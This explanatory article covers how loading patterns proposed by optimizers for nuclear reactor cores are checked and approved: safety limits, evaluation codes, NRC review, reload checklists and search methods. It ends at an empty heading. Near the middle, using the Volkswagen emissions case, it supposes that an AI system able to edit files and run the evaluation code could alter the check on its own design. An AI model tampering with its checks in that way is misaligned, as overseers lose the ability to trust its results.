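# How to qualify a design found by an optimizer for safety-critical use: nuclear core design and its lessons for AI

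## What a core design is and which limits it must meet

At a plant that is already running, nuclear core design means choosing which fuel goes where in the reactor. Engineers do this before every operating cycle, the period between two refuellings, and record the result as a loading pattern, which assigns a piece of fuel to each position in the core. For decades they have left much of the comparing to search programs, also called optimizers, which propose thousands of patterns and keep the good ones. Before a highly ranked pattern can be loaded, someone still has to show that the core will stay within its safety limits. This is an example of qualification, which means showing, to an agreed standard, that an artifact (the thing designed, here a loaded core) or a tool is fit for a stated safety-critical use. Engineers who receive mechanical parts, chips or programs from AI systems now face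 the same task.

### Fuel and the operating cycle

A pressurized water reactor makes heat by splitting uranium nuclei inside a vessel of water under high pressure. The water carries the heat away. It also acts as a moderator, which means it slows the neutrons released by each split so that they are more likely to split other nuclei.

The fuel consists of ceramic pellets of uranium dioxide, stacked in a thin, sealed metal tube called the cladding. A filled tube is a fuel rod, and a fuel assembly is a bundle of rods that is loaded and removed as one unit. *Design and simulation of reactor operating cycle* (Kuopanportti, 2019) describes the Loviisa plant in Finland for students, from the operator's side. Each assembly there has 126 rods and about 126 kg of uranium, and each core has 313 assemblies.

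Enrichment is the share of the uranium that is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. It is 0.7% in natural uranium and roughly 3 to 5% in fresh fuel for these reactors. Burnup is the heat the fuel has produced so far per kilogram of uranium, which indicates how much of the fuel has been used. A burnable absorber is a material, such as gadolinium, that is mixed into fresh fuel. It captures neutrons early on, when the fuel is most reactive, and is used up as it does so.

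To refuel a pressurized water reactor, operators have to shut it down and open the vessel, which takes so long that they combine it with maintenance. According to *Reload Design and Core Management in Operating Nuclear Power Plants* (2020) from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), operators usually replace a third, a quarter or a fifth of the assemblies, then run the reactor for 12 to 24 months. Replacing and rearranging the assemblies is called a reload.

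Designers rearrange the assemblies that stay in the core because their positions strongly affect where power is produced and how many neutrons escape. Early designers aimed for the flattest possible distribution of power, since their calculations were too inaccurate for anything bolder. Later designers moved well-burned assemblies to the edge of the core, where they let fewer neutrons escape than fresher fuel would. This makes the same fuel last longer and exposes the steel vessel to less radiation, but it also raises power in the middle of the core, where power is already highest. Much of core design involves balancing these effects.

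In practice, an operator cannot keep repeating one good loading pattern, because the used fuel is never quite in the state the plan assumed. An assembly may leak, an outage may overrun, or the grid may need a longer cycle. The IAEA therefore treats every reload as a separate design.

### The limits and the damage behind them

Reactivity measures how far the chain reaction is from a steady state. It equals (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. It is zero when power is constant, positive when power is growing and negative when the reaction is dying out. Engineers express it in pcm, and 1 pcm is a reactivity of 0.00001. A newly loaded core has a large surplus of reactivity, which must last the whole cycle. Control rods, burnable absorbers and boron dissolved in the water offset the surplus until it is used up. Suddenly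 losing one of these could raise the power fast enough to break the fuel.

A peaking factor is the ratio of the highest local power in the core to the average. Limits on it keep the hottest fuel pellets from melting and from swelling enough to crack the cladding, which would let radioactive material into the water.

Departure from nucleate boiling is the point at which the small bubbles on a hot rod merge into a film of steam. Steam removes heat poorly, so the cladding heats up sharply and may fail. Designers track the ratio of the heat flux at which the film would form to the actual heat flux. For pressurized water reactors, the IAEA's *Design of the Reactor Core for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) recommends a minimum ratio high enough that, with 95% probability at 95% confidence, the hottest rod avoids departure from nucleate boiling in normal operation and foreseeable disturbances.

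The moderator temperature coefficient is the change in reactivity per degree of warming in the water. It should be negative, so that the chain reaction slows when the core heats up. With a positive value, heating would raise the power, which would cause more heating. A very negative value is also dangerous, because a rush of cold water then adds a lot of reactivity. Accident analysts therefore need both an upper and a lower limit. In a standard Loviisa pattern, the coefficient goes from about −27 pcm per degree Celsius at the start of the cycle to −53 at the end.

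The shutdown margin is how far the reactor would be from sustaining a chain reaction once the control rods are in, usually assuming that the most effective rod is stuck outside the core. Without this margin, the reactor could return to power after an emergency stop, perhaps while the cooling system is damaged. At Loviisa, with that rod stuck out and no extra boron, the core must stay shut down at least until it has cooled to 174 °C.

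All these quantities change during a cycle, and the worst moment may come after the first day, so designers have to check a pattern over the whole cycle. Kuopanportti notes that with gadolinium in the fuel, the margin on water temperature at Loviisa can be smallest in mid-cycle, when the gadolinium has burned away.

### From damage to design limit

A reload calculation does not directly show any of the damage just described. Engineers connect the damage to the calculation through a chain of steps, which the ejection of a control rod illustrates.

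1. Fuel specialists establish what the fuel can bear: how hot a pellet may get, how far the cladding may stretch.
2. Accident analysts calculate what happens if pressure shoots a control rod out of the core. The size of the power surge depends on how much reactivity that rod was holding down. They assume a deliberately high value and show that the fuel survives, or that the damage stays within what the rules accept for so rare an event.
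3. The assumed value becomes a limit on the design. No rod in a future core may hold down more reactivity than that.
4. The core designer predicts the value for the new loading pattern.
5. The distance between the prediction and the limit is the margin.

The IAEA calls this the indirect method and reports that it is far more common than the direct method, in which analysts repeat the accident analysis with each new core's actual values. If every parameter on the list falls within the range that the existing accident analysis assumed, that analysis also covers the new core. This makes an automatic search practical, because a program can compare each candidate with a list of numbers instead of simulating dozens of accidents.

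The shortcut works only for the kinds of fuel and loading patterns the list was drawn up for. The IAEA's *Core Management and Fuel Handling for Nuclear Power Plants* (2022) recommends a new safety analysis whenever the characteristics of the fuel or loading patterns change. An optimizer could produce an unfamiliar kind of pattern that meets every limit on the list but poses dangers the list doesn't cover.

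The margin is also needed because the prediction may be wrong. At Loviisa, a fresh fuel rod may produce at most 325 watts of heat per centimetre of its length. Designers multiply the calculated value by an engineering factor of 1.115 before comparing it with this limit, so a pattern passes only if the calculated value is about 291 watts per centimetre or less. But larger safety margins usually mean worse use of the fuel, as Kuopanportti observes.

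Optimizers tend to produce designs close to the limits they are given. In *Plant Reload Optimization Framework Overview & Demonstration*, Kim, Abdo and colleagues (2024) ran a search program from Idaho National Laboratory on a generic core of 157 assemblies, with an upper limit of 2.1 on one peaking factor and 1.48 on another. The three solutions shown had values of 2.090, 2.092 and 2.098 for the first factor, and 1.466, 1.479 and 1.476 for the second. The closest value is within 0.1% of its limit. This is expected, because the cheapest cores generally lie close to the limits and the program was set up to find them. But a calculation error that would be harmless in a design with more margin could mean that such a core actually exceeds a limit.

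### How engineers calculate a core

To find these values, an evaluation code, the software that predicts how a given design will behave, has to calculate how neutrons move through the core. Their movement follows the neutron transport equation, which accounts for position, direction and energy. Solving this equation in full detail for every rod, at every stage of a cycle, takes too long for routine design, so engineers split the problem in two.

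CASMO5 and SIMULATE5, from Studsvik Scandpower, are a typical pair of codes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examined them for use on pressurized water reactors in its *Final Safety Evaluation for Studsvik Scandpower Inc. Topical Report SSP-14-P01/028-TR* (2017).

CASMO5, the lattice code, solves the transport equation rod by rod in a two-dimensional slice of a single assembly, with the neutrons sorted into more than 500 energy groups. It also tracks how each rod's composition changes as the fuel burns. Engineers repeat the calculation for many combinations of burnup, temperature and boron concentration. From each solution, the code derives averaged cross sections, which measure how likely neutrons are to cause fission, be absorbed or scatter in that section of fuel. A linking program, CMSLINK5, compiles the results into a library.

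SIMULATE5 is the nodal code. It divides the whole core into blocks, called nodes, with sides of about 15 cm, looks up the cross sections for each node's current state, and solves a simpler equation, the diffusion equation, in three dimensions. Power heats the water and the fuel, which changes the cross sections and therefore the power, so the code repeats the calculation until the values agree. It then simulates a little more fuel burnup and runs the calculation again. The final results give the designer the cycle length, the peaking factors, the boron concentration and the coefficients.

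The arrangement is fast because the slow calculation runs only once for each type of fuel, and its results are reused for every loading pattern built from that fuel. Kuopanportti estimates about three seconds per pattern. The averaging loses some accuracy. Errors also arise because the measured nuclear data behind the cross sections are uncertain, and because a real assembly never has exactly the dimensions and temperature in the input file.

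### Why programs do the searching

Even at three seconds per arrangement, an exhaustive search would take too long. Kim and colleagues put the number of possible arrangements for a pressurized water core above 10^30, and at 7.1 × 10^32 in their example, even though they required the four quarters of the core to match. Such counts vary enormously with what the designer holds fixed. For one Russian-designed reactor with 163 positions, the IAEA starts from 163!, about 2 × 10^291, and reduces this to 1.1 × 10^28 by designing only a sixth of the core and repeating it. At Loviisa, strict symmetry and a fixed pattern for the fresh fuel leave 19! arrangements, about 10^17. Checking them all at three seconds each would take about 11 billion years.

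Experienced designers narrow the choice with rules of thumb. In a worked example from the IAEA, fixing the places of the fresh and the oldest assemblies leaves 720 arrangements, few enough to try every one. If none of these is good enough, the designer has to loosen a rule. Search programs can search more widely, and in Kuopanportti's experience they tend to find solutions that an experienced engineer would not have looked for. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics*, a 2025 review, gives the computing burden as the reason for adding machine-learned shortcuts to the search.

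Optimizing the core saves a meaningful but modest amount of money. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025), US plants spent an average of $31.76 per megawatt-hour in 2023, of which $5.32, or about 17%, was for fuel. The total excludes interest, property taxes and spent fuel storage, so fuel's share of the full cost is smaller. Kim and colleagues give a typical cost of about $43 million for a yearly reload, and the IAEA estimates that optimization often saves 0.5 to 5% of the assemblies. If cost is proportional to the number of assemblies, that is very roughly $200,000 to $2 million per reload. Across a fleet, these savings would pay for the software and staff many times over.

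### Who has to show what

Trust in a core design depends on trust in the calculations behind it, which engineers both verify and validate. Verification shows that a code solves its equations correctly, while validation shows that its predictions agree with measurements. A nodal code could pass every verification test, solving the diffusion equation very precisely, and still fail validation because its cross sections are poor. The IAEA recommends that, where possible, the people who run validation tests should not know the experimental results beforehand, so that they cannot tune the code to match. Qualification is broader than either because it ties the evidence to a particular use, so a code with an excellent record on one type of fuel is not automatically qualified for another.

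Four parties share the work. The fuel vendor makes the assemblies and states what they can withstand. The code developer writes the evaluation code, documents its methods and compares its results with measurements. Studsvik Scandpower did this for CASMO5 and SIMULATE5, using evidence that included data from 63 operating cycles at seven reactor units. The plant operator chooses the loading pattern, or hires someone to do so, and must ensure that the methods are suitable, the staff are competent and the important results are independently checked. The regulator sets the general rules, reviews the case and can refuse it.

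One company may fill several of these roles. Fortum, which runs Loviisa, has written some of its own evaluation codes and has used its own search program since 2012. Fortum's limits come from the accident analyses, the fuel vendor and the Finnish regulator, STUK. For each new cycle, Fortum must send STUK a report for approval at least one week before it plans to close the reactor vessel lid.

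## Deciding which tool needs approval: the search program or the evaluation code

In US practice, the evaluation code that checks a reload's loading pattern needs approval for the safety case, but the search program that proposed the pattern does not. The NRC reviews the evaluation code and the limits a core must meet. It generally gives the search program little or no review, because engineers recalculate the chosen pattern with approved methods before it is loaded.

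It makes sense to require approval for the evaluation code rather than the search program, because a faulty evaluation code could accept an unsafe core. A faulty search program may propose a pattern that breaks a limit, but the recalculation should expose this, and only some time is lost. It may also miss a better pattern, and then the operator pays more for fuel. If the evaluation code accepts only safe cores, safety doesn't depend on whether the pattern came from a program, an engineer or a random draw.

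### How the NRC approves an evaluation code

Developers usually seek approval through a topical report, which describes a method once so that operators can cite it in many later applications. The NRC's *Topical Report Process* (2022) sets out the procedure:

1. The developer may meet the staff to discuss scope and schedule, then submits a complete report. It normally pays the full cost of the review.
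2. The staff decide whether the report is complete enough to review, for complex reports within about 60 days.
3. They draft a safety evaluation with "holes" where evidence is missing, and send the developer written requests for that information.
4. They may also audit the developer, going through detailed calculations with its engineers. If they want to rely on something they see there, the developer must submit it formally.
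5. The staff issue a safety evaluation with limitations and conditions. A limitation states where the method applies, such as a range of pressures. A condition states what an operator must add when using the method, such as data from its own plant.
6. The developer publishes the approved version, with "-A" added to its title. Operators can then cite it, and the NRC checks only that it applies to their plant.

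A complex review can take about two years, and a minor revision about six months. If the developer cannot answer a question, the staff may restrict the method's use or close the review.

Approval of CASMO5 and SIMULATE5, the codes described earlier, took 21 months. Studsvik submitted its report in December 2015. CASMO5 merges its several hundred energy groups into fewer groups before it calculates a whole assembly, and the NRC asked whether this loses accuracy. Studsvik replied that the code first calculates each type of rod in full energy detail and uses the result to weight the merging. The staff audited the work for five days in early 2017 and approved the report that September. Studsvik had also listed the materials and conditions it wanted the approval to cover, including enrichments up to 10%. The staff warned that they might not accept the whole range, and a separate decision in 2026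 dealt with higher-enriched fuel.

The review described in AREVA's *The ARCADIA Reactor Analysis System for PWRs Methodology Description and Benchmarking Results* (2013) took almost three years. AREVA, a reactor vendor, had tested its lattice code against critical experiments, in which a small arrangement of fuel just sustains a chain reaction. The NRC staff pointed out that all these experiments used fresh fuel at low temperature, but the code's accuracy might change as fuel burns. AREVA's first answer did not satisfy the staff, who asked for a comparison with another code.

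Under Chapter 4.3 of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2007), which guides staff reviews of nuclear design, analytical methods should represent the state of the art, and validation experiments should adequately represent the reactor's fuel and cover a sufficient range of conditions. The chapter sets no specific criteria for analytical methods or data, so reviewers have to judge what is adequate. To help them judge, they compare results with those for reactors they have already reviewed. They look for unexplained differences between nearly identical reactors, and for results that have stayed the same although the core has changed. The lack of specific criteria leaves room for new methods, but developers cannot know in advance exactly how much evidence will be enough.

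### What an operator can change without asking

Until the late 1980s, US operators generally needed a licence amendment for each new cycle, even if they used approved methods. The technical specifications, which are part of a plant's licence, contained numbers that usually changed with each new core, such as how far operators could insert the control rods at each power level. If an operator had calculated the new numbers with an approved method, the NRC had little to do except confirm this.

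The NRC's *Removal of Cycle-Specific Parameter Limits from Technical Specifications* (1988), known as Generic Letter 88-16, let operators avoid these amendments by moving the numbers into a separate document, the core operating limits report. The technical specifications would still require the plant to stay within the limits and would list the approved methods for calculating them. An operator could then change the values without prior approval if it used those methods and met every applicable limit of the safety analysis. The operator would send each new report to the NRC, which could watch for trends.

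In effect, the NRC stopped approving the numbers for each core and relied on its approval of the method used to calculate them. Finland's regulator still approves a report for each new cycle at Loviisa.

For other changes to a plant, operators apply the test in 10 CFR 50.59, a federal regulation. Its current text appears in the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, part of the online edition of US regulations. An operator needs a licence amendment if a change requires new technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. In summary, these cover changes that would:

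- more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of a safety equipment malfunction, or the consequences of either (four criteria);
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result (two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the cladding;
- depart from a method of evaluation described in the plant's final safety analysis report, the document that sets out the safety case for the plant.

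The last criterion covers the evaluation code. An operator may alter part of the described method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved it for the intended application. Replacing an evaluation code can therefore require an amendment even if the core is unremarkable. A new search program would not count as a departure from the described method, as long as the safety analysis does not rely on the program to show that the core meets its limits.

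An operator that makes changes without prior approval must still record why each one needs no amendment and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. The details of the test may change, because NRC (2026) accepts a risk-informed alternative to the eight criteria and a presidential order of May 2025 requires the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole.

### The reload checklist

To use these rules, an operator has to know whether the existing accident analysis covers the new core. Westinghouse, a reactor vendor, used the indirect method described earlier and called it bounding analysis. According to *Westinghouse reload safety evaluation methodology*, analysts choose inputs for the original analysis that are extreme enough to cover the values expected in all later cycles.

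Virginia Power's *Reload Nuclear Design Methodology* (1986) describes how one US utility applied this method. While choosing a pattern, its designers checked the radial peaking factor, the moderator temperature coefficient and the shutdown margin. Once they had a final pattern, they checked 28 parameters used as inputs to the analysis of 20 kinds of accident. Eleven described the core in general, eight came from simulating particular accidents, and nine concerned fuel performance and cooling.

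The engineers calculated these values under deliberately unfavourable conditions. These conditions depended on the accident, since some accidents are worse when the temperature effect is strong and others when it is weak. One entry on the list was a curve of how much reactivity the control rods remove as they drop into the core in an emergency stop. If the new core's rods removed less than the reference curve at any point in the drop, the engineers had to assess the effect.

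If a parameter was slightly outside its bound, the engineers could estimate the effect from the accident's known sensitivity to it. For larger or less predictable effects, they had to repeat the accident analysis. If the results were unacceptable, they could tighten the operating limits or change the loading pattern. The NRC noted that Virginia Power had no numerical rule for deciding when an estimate was enough, but accepted the practice because the company promised to document the exact values and reasoning each time.

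Let *C*(*p*) be the severity of an accident in a core with parameters *p*, and let *L* be the limiting values used in the original analysis. The checklist assumes that if every parameter is on the safe side of its limiting value, then *C*(*p*) ≤ *C*(*L*), so the accident can be no worse than the one already analysed.

In its evaluation of Virginia Power's method, the NRC identified three main assumptions behind skipping a new accident analysis when a core's parameters are on the safe side of their reference values. The list of parameters must include every one that matters to the accident, the accident's severity must only rise or only fall as each parameter increases, and the parameters must not alter one another's effects. Otherwise a value that is safe in one core might be harmful in combination with another core's values. The NRC considered the assumptions about direction and independence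 generally valid as long as the parameters stayed fairly close to their reference values. An optimizer could find an unusual pattern whose values are far from the reference, which would weaken the argument for skipping a new analysis even if those values are on the safe side.

The evaluation also raised the problem that Westinghouse had set the limiting values with its own codes, while Virginia Power calculated the new core with different ones. A systematic difference between the two sets of codes could make a core appear within a bound when it was not. Virginia Power replied that it had not encountered such differences. The company had expected its method to work in principle for cores with fuel from other vendors, but the NRC approved it only for Westinghouse fuel in Westinghouse plants.

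### Does the NRC really leave the search alone?

In the reviews discussed here, the NRC largely examined the evaluation code rather than the search program. Its evaluation of Virginia Power's method summarizes how the company optimizes a loading pattern, but makes findings about the codes, the calculations and the checklist, and none about the optimization. Its review of Studsvik's system mentions that engineers use the system for optimization, but the three programs under review calculate how a given core behaves and do not search for new designs. Chapter 4.3 of the NRC's review plan lists power distributions, control rods and analytical methods among the areas to review, but not how the designer found the loading pattern.

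*Mitsubishi Reload Evaluation Methodology* (2013), a vendor's description of its own process, gives the same impression. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries treats the loading pattern as "preliminary" until it has compared the pattern with the existing safety analysis, and it calls this comparison the most important phase of the reload design. These are only a handful of documents, and none formally exempts search programs. The practice follows from what the rules require operators to show.

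The review of AREVA's system comes closest to an exception. The system includes a module called POSEIDON, which moves assemblies between positions in the simulated core and tracks their history, but AREVA does not describe it as searching for patterns. The NRC staff asked whether each rod's burnup record stayed with the rod when its assembly moved, and AREVA confirmed that it did.

They had good reason to ask, because the evaluation code depends on those records. If the records were wrong, an approved code could accurately calculate the behavior of a core that did not exist. A search program that wrote the input files for the final check would pose the same risk. A program therefore needs review if the check relies on anything it produces, whatever its official purpose.

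### Tools for aircraft and car software

The aviation and car industries follow a similar principle. DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft, and a companion document, DO-330, covers the tools used to develop and check that software. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if a team uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required step and does not verify its output as the standard requires.

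Suppose a program turns an engineer's diagram into flight-control code. The team has to qualify the program only if it skips some of the reviews and tests that the standard requires for that code because it trusts the program. DO-330 has five levels of rigor for qualification, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A code generator for the most critical flight software would need TQL-1, which is about as demanding as the requirements for the software itself.

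A tool that can only fail to detect an error, such as one that measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, usually needs only TQL-5, because aviation teams normally have other checks that might catch what it misses. If they use the tool to justify dropping other verification steps, the required level can rise to TQL-4. In nuclear practice the checker gets the most attention, because the evaluation code supports almost the whole safety case for a reload before startup, which makes an error in it more serious.

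ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, assigns each tool a tool confidence level (TCL). The level depends on whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one, and if so, how confident the team is that it would prevent or catch the error. A tool is at TCL1 and needs no qualification if a malfunction could do no such harm, or if the team is highly confident that it would prevent or catch the error. Otherwise, the tool is at TCL2 or TCL3, and the team has to provide evidence, for example by validating the tool or assessing how its developer built it.

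Neither set of rules governs reactor cores, but both would treat a fully checked search program leniently. Both also base the decision on how a team uses the tool. The same search program could be exempt in one project but need qualification in another where engineers skip the recalculation.

### When the argument fails

Leaving the search program unreviewed is justified only if the list of limits is complete, the check covers every limit on the list, and the program cannot influence the check.

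Fuel densification shows how a list of safety limits can be incomplete. In the early 1970s, engineers found that fuel pellets could shrink during operation and leave gaps in the column of fuel inside a rod. The gaps caused local power spikes, and the cladding could collapse into them. A core could meet every limit then in use and still have this problem, and calculating those limits more accurately would not have revealed it. The NRC cites densification as an example of a problem it handles through special reviews across many plants, outside the normal review of a single design. By 1986, Virginia Power's checklist included the power spike and the shrinkage of the fuel column.

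A check can also miss a violation of a listed limit if it leaves out the situation in which the violation would occur. Virginia Power ran two plants, Surry and North Anna, with different protection against a control rod accidentally dropping into the core. At Surry, the protection system stopped the automatic controller from withdrawing other rods in response. North Anna relied on the sudden fall in neutrons to trigger a shutdown. But a rod with little effect on reactivity might not cause a large enough fall. If it dropped near the detector that guided the controller, the controller might withdraw other rods to compensate, and power could rise elsewhere in the core.

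Virginia Power therefore ran extra calculations for North Anna, including cases in which two rods dropped together. An engineer who reused the Surry checks at North Anna would have compared the peaking factor with the right limit but might never have calculated its worst value. Even an optimizer with no fault in its code could make missing that value more likely, because the effect of each control rod depends partly on the fuel around it.

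Volkswagen's diesel cars show what happens when whoever proposes a design can influence the check on it. In 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million cars contained software that could recognize an official emissions test and reduce pollution during it. The measurements were accurate, but they did not show how much the cars polluted on the road.

Although a reactor core cannot recognize that someone is analysing it, the company that wants to load a pattern often runs the approved code itself, choosing the inputs and deciding how to treat borderline results. In 1995 the NRC proposed letting operators that met certain criteria use previously approved methods without submitting a topical report to show that they were qualified. According to the NRC's *Issue 183*, the staff later concluded that less oversight was not justified. They were concerned that operators might apply approved methods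 improperly, and that cores containing several fuel designs were making the analysis more complex.

At Virginia Power, safety engineers listed the limits, reactor engineers calculated the new core's values, and the safety engineers then judged the results. This division made it harder for the people who wanted a pattern accepted to decide what counted as acceptable, although both groups belonged to the same department and worked closely together. A conventional search program has no access to this process unless engineers grant it, but an AI system that can edit files and run the evaluation code may be able to change the check itself.

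## How the search works and why its best design looks better than it is

A loading-pattern search runs in a loop. The program proposes a pattern, the evaluation code calculates how that core would behave, and the program turns the results into a score. It then accepts or rejects the pattern and uses what it has kept to make the next proposal. One run may repeat this loop tens of thousands of times. Some programs speed it up with a surrogate, a fast model trained to imitate the evaluation code. Researchers first tried surrogates for reloads at the end of the twentieth century, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics*.

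### Turning a core into a score

The score starts from an objective, usually a long cycle from a given stock of fuel or a low cost for a given cycle length. The safety limits are constraints. When a pattern breaks one, most programs subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. If they instead discarded every pattern that breaks a limit, they would discard almost all patterns early in the search and could not distinguish those just outside a limit from those far outside it.

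Seurin and Shirvan (2024), in *Surpassing legacy approaches to PWR core reload optimization with single-objective Reinforcement learning*, did this for a Westinghouse-type reactor with 193 assemblies, 89 of them fresh. In slightly simplified notation, the score of a pattern was

*f* = −*C* − 25,000 × Σ ((*x* − *c*)/*c*)² + *B*

Here *C* is the cost of electricity with the pattern. The sum runs over the limits that the pattern breaks, where *x* is the calculated value and *c* the limit. *B* is a bonus of 1 for a pattern that breaks no limit. The penalty for exceeding one limit by 1% was 2.5 points, nearly half the electricity cost of about 5.6 for good patterns. Because the formula squares the violation, the penalty for exceeding a limit by 0.1% was only 0.025 points. The bonus kept the search from accepting such a small violation to get slightly cheaper fuel.

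The limits included two peaking factors, burnup, and the boron concentration in the water. One peaking factor compares the power at the hottest point in the core with the average, and the other does the same for the hottest whole rod. When the water warms, it expands and carries some of its boron out of the core, so a high boron concentration makes the moderator temperature coefficient less negative.

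Setting the penalties takes judgement. In *Pressurized-Water Reactor Core Design using Multi-Objective Plant Fuel Reload Optimization Platform* (2024), Kim, Abdo and colleagues chose their penalty weights by intuition. They gave boron four times the weight of each peaking factor because boron is closely tied to cycle length. Badly chosen weights can waste computing time or produce a winning design that fails the later recalculation.

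### Simulated annealing

The simplest search accepts a new pattern only if it scores better than the current one. It soon gets stuck at a pattern that no small change can improve, even though much better patterns exist. Simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes accepting a worse pattern. It is named after the slow cooling of metal, which lets the atoms settle into an orderly structure.

Let *E* be the quantity to minimize, such as cost plus penalties. The program makes a small change to the current pattern, for example by swapping two assemblies, and calculates Δ*E*, the new value minus the old. It accepts the change with probability

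- *P* = 1 if Δ*E* ≤ 0
- *P* = exp(−Δ*E*/*T*) if Δ*E* > 0

*T* is called the temperature, although it has nothing to do with heat in the reactor. The program accepts a pattern that is worse by one point about 37% of the time at *T* = 1, but only about once in 22,000 tries at *T* = 0.1. It starts with a high temperature so that it can explore very different patterns, then gradually lowers the temperature until it accepts only improvements.

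In the parallel version that Seurin and Shirvan tested, many processors each run their own search at a shared temperature. At the end of each stage, every processor restarts from one of the best patterns found so far, with better patterns more likely to be picked.

Stevens's doctoral thesis at Purdue University, *A hybrid method for in-core optimization*, compared annealing with two methods that make only local improvements. One test was a large problem whose best solution Stevens already knew from an exhaustive count. All three methods could improve a pattern, but only annealing performed robustly across different problems. According to Seurin and Shirvan, the US utilities Duke Energy and Southern Nuclear sometimes use annealing-based programs called FORMOSA-P and ROSA, while Constellation Energy has preferred to design patterns by hand.

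### Genetic algorithms and Idaho's platform

A genetic algorithm works on a population of patterns at once. It combines parts of two good patterns into a new one (crossover) and occasionally makes random changes (mutation). It keeps the best patterns for the next generation.

Idaho National Laboratory's reload optimization platform uses a version called NSGA-II, which can pursue two objectives at the same time, such as a long cycle and cheap fuel. One pattern dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The procedure is as follows:

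1. Generate *N* random patterns and calculate each one.
2. Produce *N* more by crossover and mutation, which gives 2*N* in all.
3. Put the patterns that no other pattern dominates into a first group. Set them aside, find the undominated patterns among the rest, and continue until every pattern has a group.
4. Fill the next generation with the first group, then the second, and so on up to *N* patterns. If a group is too large for the remaining places, take the patterns that differ most from their neighbours.
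5. Repeat from step 2.

The search produces a range of compromises, and an engineer picks one. In the demonstration with the intuitive weights, Kim and colleagues ran 50 generations of 50 patterns for a generic core of 157 assemblies. Of the 2,500 patterns, 1,772 were distinct, 40 met all three limits, and 11 of those 40 were undominated. With 100 patterns per generation, the program found 903 that met the limits.

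Used fuel complicates crossover because each assembly has its own history and can appear only once in a pattern. If a program exchanged sections of two patterns, the new pattern might contain one assembly twice and another not at all. Idaho's platform repairs the rest of the pattern after each exchange so that every assembly appears exactly once. Its mutations swap two assemblies, which keeps the stock of fuel unchanged.

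In *A Full-scale Demonstration of Pressurized Water Reactor Core Design Optimization* (2024), Kim, Abdo and colleagues used a single-objective genetic algorithm with these operators on a generic model of the AP1000, a Westinghouse pressurized water reactor. The core had 52 fresh assemblies, 52 used for one cycle, 52 used for two and one used for three. All were enriched to 4%, and none contained burnable absorber. The program could move assemblies but not replace them. It had to find the longest cycle while keeping boron and the two peaking factors no higher than in a reference core.

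The run began with random arrangements and covered 200 generations of 100 patterns each. It matched the reference core after about 85 generations. The final pattern had a cycle of 353.5 days at full power, compared with 353.2 for the reference, and its peaking factors were about 6% lower. The developers estimate that the platform could eventually save 5 to 10% of a reactor's fuel cost, or $2 million to $5 million a year. A gain of 0.3 days is weak evidence for that estimate, but the test kept the stock of fuel fixed, so it could not have shown a fuel saving.

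The developers intend the platform to analyse promising patterns as well as rank them. *Pressurized-Water Reactor Core Design Demonstration* (Kim, Abdo and colleagues, 2023) describes passing a promising pattern to RELAP5-3D, a code for accident analysis, and then to TRANSURANUS, a code for fuel rod behaviour. This could bring some of the accident calculations behind the usual list of limits into the search. The project has also begun a pilot with Constellation and Studsvik.

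### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a neural network called the policy proposes the patterns. For each position in the core, it assigns a probability to each available choice of fuel. The program draws a pattern from these probabilities, the evaluation code calculates how that core would perform, and the score serves as a reward. A second network predicts the score. If a pattern does better than predicted, training makes the choices that led to it more likely, and if it does worse, less likely. Annealing proposes changes at random and uses the score only to accept or reject them, whereas reinforcement learning uses the score to change how it proposes later patterns.

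Seurin and Shirvan used a common form of this method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can shift in one update. They compared it with annealing, a genetic method, a hybrid, and tabu search, which tries many small changes and takes the best one it has not made recently. They ran each method ten times on each of five test problems, with up to 20,000 patterns per run. They simulated every pattern with SIMULATE3, a predecessor of the SIMULATE5 code described earlier.

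PPO had the best average result on four of the five problems, and the genetic method won the fifth. But PPO's advantage was statistically significant on only two problems, so the evidence doesn't fully support the paper's general claim that PPO is superior. Seurin and Shirvan also cite an earlier comparison by other researchers in which PPO beat a genetic algorithm but lost to annealing. The best method seems to depend on the problem and on how carefully each program is tuned.

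In a longer run of 50,000 patterns on the standard problem, only PPO found a pattern that met every constraint. The best pattern from annealing was slightly cheaper, at 5.588 compared with 5.605, but it was unacceptable only because its calculated rod peaking factor of 1.455 exceeded the limit of 1.45 by 0.3%.

### Why good designs end close to their limits

A thorough search uses up any spare room under a limit to get a longer cycle or cheaper fuel, which is why the Idaho designs described at the start ended so close to their limits. The table shows how close the best designs came in the long PPO run and in the AP1000 demonstration.

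| Study | Quantity | Limit | Best design | Distance below limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seurin and Shirvan | Peaking factor, hottest point | 1.85 | 1.815 | 1.9% |
| | Peaking factor, hottest rod | 1.45 | 1.436 | 1.0% |
| | Boron (parts per million) | 1,200 | 1,178 | 1.8% |
| | Peak burnup (GWd per tonne) | 62 | 61.4 | 0.9% |
| Kim and colleagues | Peaking factor, hottest point | 1.901 | 1.781 | 6.3% |
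| | Peaking factor, hottest rod | 1.552 | 1.463 | 5.7% |
| | Boron (parts per million) | 1,457.2 | 1,456.94 | 0.02% |

Only limits that conflict with the objective have this effect. A longer cycle needs more excess reactivity at the start, and the AP1000 model had no burnable absorber, so dissolved boron had to offset most of it. The boron limit therefore kept the search from lengthening the cycle further, while the peaking factors ended well below their limits.

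Suppose a code's errors in the peaking factor at the hottest point are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5%. A core whose calculated value is 1.9% below the limit then has about a 10% chance of actually exceeding it, compared with a few in a million for a core 6.3% below.

If designers add an allowance for error, as at Loviisa, the search pushes designs up to the tightened limit instead, and safety depends on whether the allowance is large enough. The calculation above is also too optimistic because it treats the winning design's error as typical of the code's errors, even though the search chose that design partly because of its error.

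### The optimizer's curse

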